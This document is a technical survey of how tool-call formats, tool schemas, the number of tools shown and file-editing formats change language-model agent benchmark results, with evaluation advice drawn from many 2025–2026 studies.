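Johnson, Pain and West proposed the plain-language YES/NO format in *Natural Language Tools* (2025), after earlier studies found that strict output formats can reduce accuracy. They wrote 16 messages to a music venue's customer service, which had seven tools, and 16 to a mental-health assistant, which had eight. A model passed a trial only if it selected exactly the right tools. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, accuracy rose from 69.1% with native calls to 87.5% with the YES/NO format, and every model improved.

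The plain-language format also makes the model write down its thinking and then give an answer for every tool, whereas with native calls it can overlook one. Johnson and colleagues list this forced review among their five proposed explanations, and they found that native calls failed more often on messages that required several tools. A JSON object with a "thinking" field and a true-or-false value for each tool would require the same review, so testing it would separate the effect of plain language from the effect of the review.

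Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with their own code on 14 models. Accuracy was 47.4% with native calls and 62.3% with plain language, a gain of 14.9 points, and 11 of the 14 models improved. The 47.4% figure counts a condition as 0% if at least 70 of its 80 trials ended in an error. Without this correction, native calls averaged 51.9% and the gain was about 10 points.

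They also counted 51 errors with plain language and 755 with native calls. Two models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-VL, made 627 of the 755. Mistral 7B has no native tool calling and failed on all 320 trials. The other 12 models made 128 errors with native calls, against 51 with plain language.

The average gains in the two studies look similar, but the results for individual models do not:

| Model | Native, 2025 | Plain language, 2025 | Native, 2026 | Plain language, 2026 |
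|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 94% | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83% | 95% | 82.1% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 40% | 90% | 67.8% | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 95% | 69.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 92% | 80.3% | 81.9% |

Both teams used the same scenarios, messages and tool descriptions, yet Claude Sonnet 4's scores with native calls differ by 66 points. Somma and colleagues accessed the models through their own gateway and suggest that the route to the provider's interface can weaken tool calling. Claude's plain-language score was also 32 points lower in the replication, so a fault in native calling cannot fully explain the gap. The 2026 figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from incomplete data. Even so, scores from two careful implementations of native calling evidently differed by more than the average difference between the two formats in either study.

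### When models have to leave JSON

Kutschka and Geiger tested the effect of reading a notation separately from the effect of writing it. They compared two compact alternatives to JSON on four benchmarks, using five configurations of open-weight models. TOON replaces most brackets and quotation marks with indentation and tables. TRON defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it by name. In one condition, the schemas and tool results used the new notation, but the model still wrote its calls in JSON. In the other, the model also wrote its calls in the new notation.

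Most models could manage reading the notations. Average accuracy changed by between −9 and −1 points with TOON and between −14 and +3 points with TRON. Writing calls in the notations was harder, and accuracy on tasks that needed several calls at once fell to nearly zero for most combinations of model and notation. With TOON, average accuracy fell by at least four points for every model configuration.

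On tasks with several turns, each call that failed to parse led to another round of reasoning, and the extra tokens cancelled out the savings from TOON's compact notation. Qwen3-32B with thinking enabled used 8% more tokens with TOON than with JSON. In pilot runs, models also reverted to JSON when the prompt asked for a block of TOON inside a labelled text field, regardless of the format instructions.

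### Why the results conflict

Training explains much of why a model calls tools better in one format than another. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to use tools, with separate rewards for a valid format, correct use of the schema, successful execution and a correct answer. If the format does not parse, all the other rewards are zero, so a model that picks the right tool but writes the call in the wrong notation gets no credit for its choice. Kulkarni and colleagues used different tools for training and testing but kept the notation the same, so the model learned to handle new tools only in that notation. They chose JSON because it worked better than XML or no fixed structure in their tests with Qwen3-8B.

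A model trained like this may do well in its own format and badly in others, and more training could widen the difference. In *better models worse tools* (2026), a developer argues that this may be happening with newer Claude models, which could be so well adapted to Claude Code's editing tool that they have trouble with a different schema for the same job. The developer had found Claude Opus 4.5 very adaptable when it launched. This is one developer's experience, and the proposed cause is a guess.

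The studies also changed different things along with the notation. Code reduced the number of turns and supplied a calculator, and plain-language selection added a checklist. The pasted prompt in *MCPVerse* restricted what the model could write and may have left it unclear where the turn should end. Kutschka and Geiger came closest to changing only the notation, and their results favour the format the models knew. Better results for code or plain language are compatible with this finding, because fewer turns, help with arithmetic or attention to each tool can matter more than an unfamiliar notation.

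### Choosing a format and recognizing a failure

Native calling is the safest starting point for a model that supports it, because it is closest to how the model was trained. However, providers limit the number of tools, and the evaluator cannot see the whole prompt. Schemas pasted into the prompt work with any model and let the evaluator record the whole prompt, but they can make a good model score poorly, especially when the tool list is long. An evaluator who needs pasted schemas should first test both formats on a small set of tasks.

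Code suits tasks that need many calls or calculations between calls, if the model writes clean scripts and the harness can run them safely. It also gives the model a programming language, which the evaluation may not intend to allow. Plain-language selection is useful for models without native tool calling when the tools need no arguments. The published tests cover only a single choice of tools, so they provide no evidence about long agent runs.

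Some format failures are easy to recognize in a log, while others look like poor judgement by the model:

| What the log contains | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A tool result inside the model's own reply, though no tool ran | Generation continued after the call | Claude Sonnet 4 with pasted schemas |
| A script with a literal `\n`, then a syntax error | Wrong line breaks in code | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4-mini |
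| A readable call in an ordinary message, with no tool run | The parser expected another notation | Models that returned to JSON when asked for TOON |
| Valid calls, but fewer than the task needs | Trouble with parallel calls, or a cap on reply length | Claude Sonnet 5 above 70 calls |
| Several turns in a row that repeat one rejected call | Parse errors that trigger new reasoning | Qwen3-32B with TOON |
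| Errors on nearly every trial for one model only | No native support, or a faulty connection to the provider | Mistral 7B, Qwen3-VL |

Constrained decoding removes most of the syntax errors from such a log, but a model that handles the format poorly may still choose the wrong tool or arguments. In that case, only a comparison with another format will reveal the problem.

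## Deciding what counts as one tool: boundaries, names, arguments and the length of the list

Two harnesses can use the same call format and allow the same actions but still offer the model very different tools. A shop's order system might appear as one `orders` tool with a dozen operations, as a dozen separate tools, or as a hundred narrower ones. Developers usually choose for engineering reasons, such as reusing existing code or staying under a provider's limit on the number of tools, but the choice can also determine whether the model completes the task.

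### One change to an order, in nine forms

Suppose a customer wants order 4417 changed to two items with express shipping. The shop's original, or native, tool does this in one call. The other eight forms below have the same effect:

```text
Native            modify_order(order_id="4417", quantity=2, shipping="express")

Merged, flat      orders(operation="modify_order",
                         modify_order::order_id="4417",
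                         modify_order::quantity=2,
                         modify_order::shipping="express")

Merged, nested    orders(operation="modify_order",
                         arguments={order_id: "4417", quantity: 2, shipping: "express"})

Merged, union     orders(modify_order={order_id: "4417", quantity: 2, shipping: "express"})

Split             modify_order__shipping_express(order_id="4417", quantity=2)

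Nested            modify_order(options={order_id: "4417", quantity: 2, shipping: "express"})

Transaction       begin_modify_order()                        returns "t1"
                  set_order_id(txn_id="t1", order_id="4417")
                  set_quantity(txn_id="t1", quantity=2)
                  set_shipping(txn_id="t1", shipping="express")
                  commit_modify_order(txn_id="t1")

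Reference         resolve_order(query="order 4417")           returns "ref_9"
                  modify_order(order_ref="ref_9", quantity=2, shipping="express")

Discovery         list_methods(class="orders")                returns the schemas
                  invoke(class="orders", method="modify_order",
                         arguments={order_id: "4417", quantity: 2, shipping: "express"})
```

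Merging several tools into one turns the choice between them into an argument. The flat form has a separate field for every argument of every operation, and each field's name starts with the operation's name. The nested form puts the arguments of all operations into one shared object. The union form gives each operation its own object, and the model chooses an operation by filling in that operation's object. Splitting a tool moves an argument's value, such as "express", into the tool's name, so a shop with two shipping speeds needs two tools.

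The last three forms take several calls. In a transaction, nothing changes until the final call, so the system can validate or log the change first. In a reference form, the model must first look up a handle for the order. Discovery keeps the schemas out of the prompt until the model requests them.

### An experiment that changes only the schema

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, rewrote tool schemas automatically and measured how success changed. They use nine operators, or kinds of rewrite, in three families:

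- Operators on tool boundaries merge several tools into one or split one tool into several.
- Operators on a single tool nest its arguments, rename it, remove descriptions or reorder the arguments.
- Operators on the number of calls require a transaction, a reference lookup or schema discovery.

An operator can have several methods. Merging, for example, can combine all the tools of a domain or only closely related ones. Each variant $S_i$ comes from applying an operator $\mathcal{O}$ with a method $m$ to the native schema $S_0$, and it has to pass a check:

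$$S_i = \mathcal{O}(m, S_0), \qquad D_i(\tau_i^*) = a^*$$

Here $a^*$ is the reference solution to a task, written as native actions. The software rewrites it as the calls $\tau_i^*$ that the variant requires, runs them, and translates them back with a decoder $D_i$. The variant passes only if the decoded actions match the originals and the environment ends in the same state. About 50,000 such checks exposed three programming errors before any model ran. A variant may make a task longer or more confusing, but not impossible.

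The 2,748 tasks imitate requests to devices and apps such as thermostats, calendars and car navigation. The 168 native tools span 12 domains, and the model normally gets the 13 to 18 tools of one domain. Each task needs one to six native calls, and a run succeeds only if the executed actions match the reference exactly. When a call breaks the schema, the harness returns an error and the model can try again. Liu and colleagues ran nine open-weight models on 32 schemas, including the native one, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13.

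Success rates ranged from zero to 97%. Little of this variation is due to chance, because when Liu and colleagues repeated runs of two models with three random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 points.

### Merging costs more than splitting

Liu and colleagues report that merging each domain's tools into one, in the flat form, lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models, though their table of losses by model gives a median of 17. Splitting tools as far as possible produced about ten times as many tools and changed success little.

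Results vary widely around the median, both between models and between merged forms. The table shows native success in percent and the change in percentage points after a full merge for eight of the tested models.

| Model | Native | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
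| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83 | −6 | −60 | −47 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |

Gemma-4-12B fails every task with the flat form and loses only three points with the union form, while Qwen3-4B does much better with the flat form. A benchmark that used the flat form would rank these two models in the opposite order from one that used the union form.

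The nested form lowered every model's score by between 19 and 73 points. This may well be because the shared object lists the arguments of all operations together without showing which ones belong to `modify_order`. The flat form shows this with prefixes, and the union form does so with separate objects. The extra level of brackets is probably not the cause, since putting a single tool's arguments inside an object changed no model's score by more than four points.

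Success also depends on which operations share a tool. Liu and colleagues merged all 168 native tools into twelve, either by class (all climate operations together, for instance) or at random. Grouping by class raised success by 6 to 46 points for seven of the eight models in this comparison. Giving the groups their class names instead of neutral labels such as `group_01` added at most 10 points.

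The two closed models were less fragile than most of the open models, but each one's score still varied by 32 points across its 13 schemas. They did worst on the two variants that exposed all 168 operations at once, one with twelve merged tools and the other with a class prefix on every tool's name.

### Names, descriptions and the order of arguments

In the same experiment, removing all descriptions or reordering the arguments changed the success rate by at most four points for every open model. Replacing tool names with meaningless strings such as `fn_1748c5` cut Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 54% to 27% but changed the other models' rates by three points or less. Liu and colleagues argue that names and descriptions carry much the same information, so a model can usually manage with one of them.

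How much a tool's description matters depends on how informative its name is. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, whose tools rely more on their descriptions, removing the descriptions lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 23 points. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 405 investigations into natural disasters, includes a similar test. GPT-5.5 scored 8.3 points lower with meaningless tool names, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 23.6 points to a gain of 6.3, so the experiment is too small to show whether the names made a difference.

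*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) makes harsher changes. It replaces names, makes descriptions more abstract and blurs the boundaries between similar tools, which removes information that an equivalent schema would preserve. It also corrupts users' requests, tool results and run-time messages. Across seven models and 15,456 single-call test cases, corrupted tool results did the most damage. An evaluator with limited time should therefore probably check what the tools return before refining their names.

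### One action spread over several calls

For most of the older open models, transactions and schema discovery were the hardest variants. Six of the seven scored between 3% and 29% with discovery. Qwen3-4B scored 28% with transactions, although Qwen2.5-32B scored 77%. The two newest open models, from the Qwen3.5 family, scored close to their native results with both variants.

Extra calls are not harmful in themselves. Models that could handle the reference form did at least as well with it as with the native tools. But in a separate test of Qwen3-4B on customer-service tasks, replacing one lookup with a chain of three lowered success by 86 points.

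### The same variants on four public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues then placed a translating server between the model and four existing benchmarks. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, BFCL is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, AutomationBench uses tools from the automation company Zapier, and MCP-Atlas uses tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. The table shows Qwen3.5-27B's native score and how many points it gained or lost under each of seven variants.

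| Schema | τ² airline | τ² retail | BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 78 | 47 | 73 | 53 | 54 |
| Fully merged | −16 | −30 | −67 | −44 | −26 |
| One tool per class | −2 | −10 | −41 | −29 | −40 |
| Fully split | 0 | +3 | −1 | −7 | −6 |
| No descriptions | +2 | +5 | −23 | −11 | −7 |
| Arguments reordered | −6 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| Transaction | −10 | −10 | −3 | −4 | +1 |
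| Schema discovery | −8 | −1 | +2 | −5 | −9 |

Merging tools again lowers scores much more than splitting them does. The airline set has only 50 tasks, with a standard error of six or seven points, so most of the changes in its scores could be due to chance.

Qwen3.5-27B lost one point from a flat merge in the synthetic tasks but 67 points on BFCL, so the size of the loss does not carry over between them. Error handling may explain the gap, since the translating server used for BFCL silently dropped any call that broke the schema, whereas in the synthetic tasks the model got an error and another try. The tasks themselves also differ, and no experiment separated the two possible causes. Qwen3-4B, run through the same server, fell from 33% on BFCL to 3% or less with full merging, class merging or schema discovery.

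### Right action, wrong form

Fixed rules assign each failed run in the synthetic tasks to one of seven types. Four leave a visible trace: the model loops until it runs out of turns, mishandles a transaction, cannot recover from a rejected call, or picks a merged tool of the wrong class. The other three are silent, because the run ends normally with too few actions, too many actions or wrong argument values. Full merging mostly led to rejected calls, transactions led to misused transaction handles, and schema discovery led to silent errors in argument values. These labels are better for comparing groups of runs than for explaining a single run. In an audit by three language models, the majority agreed with 77% of the automatic labels it could check.

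Many of the rejected calls specified the right action in the wrong form. A model given a merged tool would write `modify_order(...)` when the schema required `orders(operation="modify_order", ...)`. To count such cases, Liu and colleagues reran the variants and executed every call whose meaning the decoder could recover. Under full merging, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from about 7% to 76%, very close to its native score, and Qwen3-4B regained 38 of the 41 points it had lost. Both models could do the tasks but got the form of the call wrong, so a harness with a more forgiving parser would have given them much higher scores.

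Executing a model's faulty calls instead of rejecting them can also lower its score. With one merged tool per class, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points worse when the harness executed such calls, because a rejection gave the model a chance to correct itself.

Constrained decoding is another remedy. The call-format experiments did not measure its effect, but Liu and colleagues tested it by forcing the first call of each run to fit the schema. Under full merging, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 7% to 74% and Gemma-4-12B from zero to 50%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B by 12 points. The setting also forces the model to call a tool in its first reply, so the results mix two effects. One sentence explaining how to call the merged tool helped Qwen3-4B about as much as the constraint did.

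An error recorded in the log can also result from an earlier mistake. If a model picks the wrong tool and then fills in that tool's arguments, a simple grader may record the failure as wrong arguments. Zheng and colleagues' scorer therefore traces each failure to the earliest step that could have caused it.

### Training on one tool list

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 tasks, using either the native schema alone or a rotation of seven schemas. Reinforcement learning on the native schema raised the native score from 77% to 82% but left most of the weaknesses in place, with schema discovery rising only from 7% to 13% and transactions from 28% to 30%. Reinforcement learning on the rotation, which included both of those variants, raised them to 75% and 62% and still improved the native score to 81%. Supervised training on worked examples from the rotation also fixed the weaknesses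 on those variants, but it lowered the native score by eight points.

The improvement from training did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of schema change. In a further supervised experiment, the success rate rose by 14.6 points on the kinds of change used in training and by 8.8 points on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 points on new kinds. On the public benchmarks, the model trained by reinforcement learning gained an average of 3 points under the rewritten schemas it had trained on and 0.3 points under those it had not.

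A developer may well change a model's tools after training. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, tested the effect of such changes in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with 13 tools, such as `Go` and `Take`, and then tested them with the tools either renamed or both renamed and consolidated into five. Renaming alone did limited damage. With the consolidated tools, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one-line tool descriptions completed 2.7% of the tasks, compared with 13.5% before training.

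A second training algorithm produced an agent that did better with the original tools, but 81% of that agent's calls were invalid after the tools were consolidated. It invented names such as `GoTo`. A model trained with slightly more help wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, calling an operation of the merged tool as if it were the tool itself. Liu and colleagues saw the same mistake with merged schemas.

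Giving models more information during training and testing reduced the drop in performance. Kim and colleagues gave one group of models full descriptions of each tool's preconditions and uses, a list of the tools currently allowed, and a note of the object the agent was carrying. With the second algorithm, the 7-billion-parameter model in this group fell from 86.9% to 69.6%, and only about 4% of its calls were invalid. A model that had the list of allowed tools with short descriptions still lost 45 points, so the list was not enough on its own.

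In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on the native schema did not reduce performance on other schemas, whereas Kim and colleagues' first model ended up performing worse than its untrained version. The number of tools may explain this difference. Liu and colleagues trained on eight domains with 111 tools in total, and a model trained on the same 13 names throughout benefits more from memorizing them. Both studies trained only models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how far commercial models depend on the tool lists in their training.

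### How many tools to show

A longer list gives the model more to read and more chances to choose wrongly, but it can also trigger limits unrelated to choosing. In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by holding synthetic office tasks fixed and showing 21 model configurations either 8 or 128 tools. Both lists included the necessary tools. The added tools were near-copies that served another workspace, region or collection of records, and the prompt explained how to tell them apart.

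With 128 tools, success fell by 17.5 points when the whole list stayed visible, and by 12.3 points when the harness cut the list to the necessary tools after the first correct call.

Most of the first penalty came from the harness's output limit, which ended a run if any reply reached 1,024 tokens. In successful runs, 99% of replies had at most 476 tokens, but many models reason before they act, and some providers count that reasoning towards the limit. The limit ended 1.6% of runs with 8 tools and 13.6% of runs with 128 tools, nearly always before the model had called any tool. The grader labelled 849 failures as tool-selection errors even though the model had called no tools in those runs.

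Xu and colleagues then raised the limit sixteenfold for the six configurations that hit it most often, and the average penalty for those configurations fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. In a separate experiment, a fourfold increase had barely helped, because the affected models still hit the limit in at least a fifth of their runs with 128 tools. An evaluator who raises a limit once and sees no improvement could therefore wrongly conclude that the limit was not the cause.

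The output limit does not explain every loss from a longer tool list. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points with 128 tools, although it almost never hit the limit. GPT-5.6 Luna never hit it in the main runs. With the longer list, Luna gained 2.8 points when the harness later shortened the list, but lost 16.7 points when the full list stayed. A full list is resent with every request and counts towards the 128,000 tokens allowed per run, which may account for part of Luna's loss. Xu and colleagues did not vary this token budget.

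Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 between 6 and 170 tools for the same disaster investigations. The six basic tools, for jobs such as reading files and running Python, were sufficient for every task. Their score, which averages the correctness of the answer and the quality of the process, was 65.0 with 6 tools and 55.2 with 170. In between it did not fall steadily:

| Tools shown | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 170 |
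|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 65.0 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 55.2 |

Some intervals in their related comparisons are 20 to 30 points wide, so the ups and downs in the middle may be noise. Cui and colleagues suggest that additional tools introduce competing methods with different assumptions about units or averaging, and that the model mixes their results. If so, what each tool adds matters more than how many there are. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Splitting about 14 tools into roughly 150 caused little loss, perhaps because the new tools differed in predictable ways, while adding the tools of eleven unrelated domains lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about six points. In Lei and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 with native calls did as well with more than 220 tools as with only those it needed.

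Many harnesses avoid long lists by searching a catalogue and showing the model a shortlist. The evaluation then partly measures the search, because a model can't call a tool that the search left out. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with a catalogue of 2,048 tools, a simple word-matching search put all the necessary tools on a 16-tool shortlist in 19.4% of cases. A search that first chose the right service and then ranked its tools did so in 77.8%. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 11 points higher with a shortlist of 20 tools, chosen by matching the task's text, than with the full list of 170.

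### What to fix before a run

An evaluator who cannot test several schemas should start from the tools' native boundaries, because splitting tools is usually safe and merging them often is not. If a provider's limit forces a merge, the evaluator should group related operations and use one argument structure for all the merged tools. Liu and colleagues found that mixing structures usually reduced performance by more than the average reduction from using each one throughout. An evaluator who has time to compare schemas can rank them fairly well on a sample of about a hundred of the real tasks.

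The following settings should then stay the same for every model and run:

- **The tool list:** names, descriptions, argument structure and order, exactly as the harness sends them, together with any sentence in the prompt that explains how to call a tool.
- **The rule for showing tools:** a constant list, a shortlist from a search, or a list that changes during the run. Xu and colleagues' shrinking list used knowledge of the right answer, which an ordinary harness does not have. With a search, the log should record whether the necessary tools reached the model.
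- **The output limit:** the number of tokens per reply, whether reasoning counts towards it, and what happens when a reply reaches it. Counting cut-off replies separately for each model shows whether the limit is affecting the scores.
- **Limits on the whole run:** tokens, calls and turns, with enough room for the longest sequence of calls that the schema requires.
- **Calls that break the schema:** whether the harness returns an error, drops the call, or executes what the model evidently meant.
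- **The provider's settings:** whether the model must call a tool, whether it may make several calls at once, and whether the provider may substitute another model. Xu and colleagues switched off such substitution and treated a mismatch as a fault in the infrastructure.

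## Choosing the file-editing command

Removing the edit command hurt SWE-agent more than any other change. An edit command needs a format for marking the passage to change and supplying the new text. These formats still vary widely, although Rombaut lists them among the features on which open-source harnesses have converged. Barbaste and colleagues count 13 in the coding agent Aider alone, each with its own prompt, and Aider picks one according to the model. Two models tested in Aider with default settings may therefore have used different edit tools.

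### One correction in six formats

Suppose `src/dates.py` contains the lines below. Line 6 is wrong, because German dates have full stops between the numbers.

```text
1  def parse_us(text):
2      parts = text.split("/")
3      return make_date(parts[2], parts[0], parts[1])
4
5  def parse_german(text):
6      parts = text.split("/")
7      return make_date(parts[2], parts[1], parts[0])
```

Each of these edits corrects it, though names and details differ between harnesses:

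```text
Whole file        write_file(path="src/dates.py",
                             content=<all seven lines, with line 6 corrected>)

Line range        edit_lines(path="src/dates.py", start=6, end=6,
                             text='    parts = text.split(".")')

Exact string      str_replace(path="src/dates.py",
                    old='def parse_german(text):\n    parts = text.split("/")',
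                    new='def parse_german(text):\n    parts = text.split(".")')

Unified diff      --- a/src/dates.py
                  +++ b/src/dates.py
                  @@ -5,3 +5,3 @@
                   def parse_german(text):
                  -    parts = text.split("/")
                  +    parts = text.split(".")
                       return make_date(parts[2], parts[1], parts[0])

apply_patch       *** Begin Patch
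                  *** Update File: src/dates.py
                  @@ def parse_german(text):
                  -    parts = text.split("/")
                  +    parts = text.split(".")
                  *** End Patch

Hashline          the file viewer shows    6:f1|    parts = text.split("/")
                  the model writes         replace 6:f1 with

parts = text.split(".")
```

The unified diff is the format Git prints. `apply_patch`, also known as V4A, is OpenAI's variant for its Codex harness. In hashline, the viewer labels every line with a short tag calculated from the line's content, and the model refers to lines by number and tag.

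| Format | What the model must reproduce exactly | When the tool rejects the edit | When the edit can succeed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Every line that should stay | Almost never | The model drops or alters an unrelated line |
| Line range | The line numbers | The numbers lie outside the file | The numbers are out of date or miscounted |
| Exact string | The old text, including spaces | The text occurs nowhere, or more than once | The tool accepts the first of several matches |
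| Unified diff | The removed lines and the lines around them | The quoted lines don't match, or the diff is malformed | The tool tolerates differences and finds a similar passage |
| `apply_patch` | The same, plus OpenAI's markers | A marker is wrong, or the quoted lines don't match | The quoted lines also occur earlier in the file |
| Hashline | The number and tag of each line it names | The tag no longer fits the line | A different line has the same tag |

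A rejected edit uses up a turn but alerts the model to the problem, while an edit in the wrong place may go unnoticed. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often edits land in the wrong place when a file has changed since the model read it. The main test, which involved no model, used 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi determined the correct result of each edit in advance, wrote the edit in several formats, and then changed the file's indentation or moved the target up or down. After a shift of one line, line-range edits corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error. Exact string replacement and unified diffs never changed the wrong place, but they often failed. Across all the disturbances, exact replacement succeeded in 17.6% of trials and unified diffs in 38% to 54%, depending on the settings.

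These rates don't show how often line numbers shift in real runs. The cause would usually be the model's own earlier edit higher up in the same file. A harness can reduce the risk by showing the new line numbers after each edit, as SWE-agent does.

The safety of string replacement depends on how the tool handles search text that occurs more than once. In the example, `parts = text.split("/")` occurs twice, so the model has to include the line above it. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), a study of models that write Dart code, describes a tool that takes the first match instead. Given the short string, that tool would break `parse_us`, leave `parse_german` unchanged and report success. The paper acknowledges this flaw and cites it as the cause of some runs in which the model declared itself finished although the code still failed. A tool that rejects repeated text avoids this problem, but it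 rejects more edits. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), a program rather than a model derived 97 edits, and 11 of them failed as search-and-replace edits, all because the search text occurred more than once. Unified diffs had no failures but needed more tokens.

*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) points out that when a harness reads search-and-replace blocks from plain text, an edit can also fail if the source code contains the same characters as the format's dividers. Aider's divider, for example, is a row of equals signs, which some documentation files also use to underline headings.

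Hashline detects most outdated references but not all. The implementation described in *hashline edit* uses two-character tags made from 16 letters, which gives 256 possible tags. If the tags are evenly spread, a changed line would keep its old tag about once in 256 times. When the model replaces a range by naming its first and last lines, the tags on those two lines also can't show whether the lines between them have changed.

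### Bölük's test of 16 models

Can Bölük, a security researcher, maintains a coding harness called oh-my-pi and built its hashline tool. In February 2026 he compared hashline with string replacement and the Codex patch format on 16 models, and published the results as *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*.

To make each task, a program took a random file from the code of React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces, and introduced a small bug, such as a swapped operator, a flipped true-or-false value or a missing early return. The model received a plain-English description of the bug, which in the published example names both the file and the function. It had tools to read, edit and write files. When it stopped, the scorer compared its file with the original, before and after automatic formatting. Each model attempted 180 tasks three times with each edit tool.

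Patches gave the worst results for nearly every model. On average, Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the 180 tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. 50.7% of Grok 4's patches failed, as did 46.2% of GLM-4.7's. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens with hashline, which Bölük attributes to the model no longer retrying failed edits.

The tenfold gain is over patches, a format that OpenAI designed for its own models. Hashline's advantage was much smaller over string replacement, which most other harnesses use. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5 points (nine tasks) above what Bölük calls Google's best attempt, apparently string replacement. Bölük writes that hashline matched or beat string replacement for most models, but a commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Improving 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon. Only the Harness Changed* counted eight of the 16 models that did worse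 with hashline.

Bölük designed the winning tool, the tasks and the scoring, so independent tests matter more than usual. The scoring rejects correct fixes that differ from the original code, although this affects all three formats. The tasks are also mechanical. When the prompt describes the bug and its approximate location, most of the work is writing the edit in the required format, so the format probably matters more than it would on SWE-bench, where the model first has to find the bug.

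The comparison may also be unfair to patches. Another commenter on Hacker News linked to the code Codex uses to constrain decoding to its patch format. Bölük suspected such a constraint existed but apparently tested patches without it. With the constraint, OpenAI's models might have done better, though the quoted lines would still have to match the file. A third commenter asked for a baseline with plain line numbers. Without one, it is unclear whether the models benefited from the tags or from not having to retype old code.

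### What other tests found

The developer nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, tried to confirm the result with another harness, three models and three programming languages. The tasks again came from small artificial bugs, with 20 per language and one attempt at each. Adding up the three models gives these totals, each out of 60:

| Language | String replacement | Hashline |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 | 41 |
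| TypeScript | 48 | 48 |
| Rust | 45 | 47 |

Hashline did no better overall and clearly worse in Python, and nwyin suspects that Python's meaningful indentation makes line-based edits more error-prone. Gemini 3 Flash, which had improved with hashline in Bölük's test, solved five fewer Python tasks with it and one more in TypeScript, the language closest to Bölük's JavaScript. A difference of one task is too small to be meaningful, and the hashline runs came from an earlier session, so the harness may have changed in between. nwyin also objects that Bölük's harness gave the model error reports from a language server, a program that checks code as an editor would. Those reports would help a model repair bad edits, perhaps more with one format than another.

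*Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can write an edit when it doesn't have to find the fix. The model is given a file before and after a real change and asked for the edit that turns the first version into the second. The 1,000 changes come from public repositories in five programming languages. The table shows the percentage of the model's edits that produced exactly the right file when applied, ignoring blank lines.

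| Model | Unified diff | Diff without line numbers | Diff with word markers | Search and replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 | 30 | 1 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81 | 69 | 8 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50 | 44 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82 | 83 | 66 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 76 | 36 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23 | 17 | 1 | 68 |

Search and replace was best for every model here except the smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, which could hardly use it. The variant with word markers replaces the plus sign, minus sign and space of an ordinary diff with ADD, DEL and CON. This was supposed to help models that confuse the signs with code, but it made most results much worse, probably because no model had seen diffs like these in training.

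The prompt mattered about as much as the format. GPT-4.1 produced a correct unified diff in 34% of cases when the prompt didn't explain the format, and in 76% when it did. Without the explanation, more than half of its answers were in V4A, the format OpenAI had trained it to write. An evaluator who left out the explanation would have mistaken the use of a different format for a serious weakness in the model.

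Two other studies favour search and replace over unified diffs. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), Llama-405B received a file and an instruction derived from a human fix. It solved 53% of the tasks with search and replace, 30% with unified diffs and 26% with a line-based diff. The paper attributes this to models learning mostly from code without a plus or minus in front of each line. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* instead says the problem is that unchanged context lines disorient the model. Neither paper's reported comparison distinguishes between these explanations.

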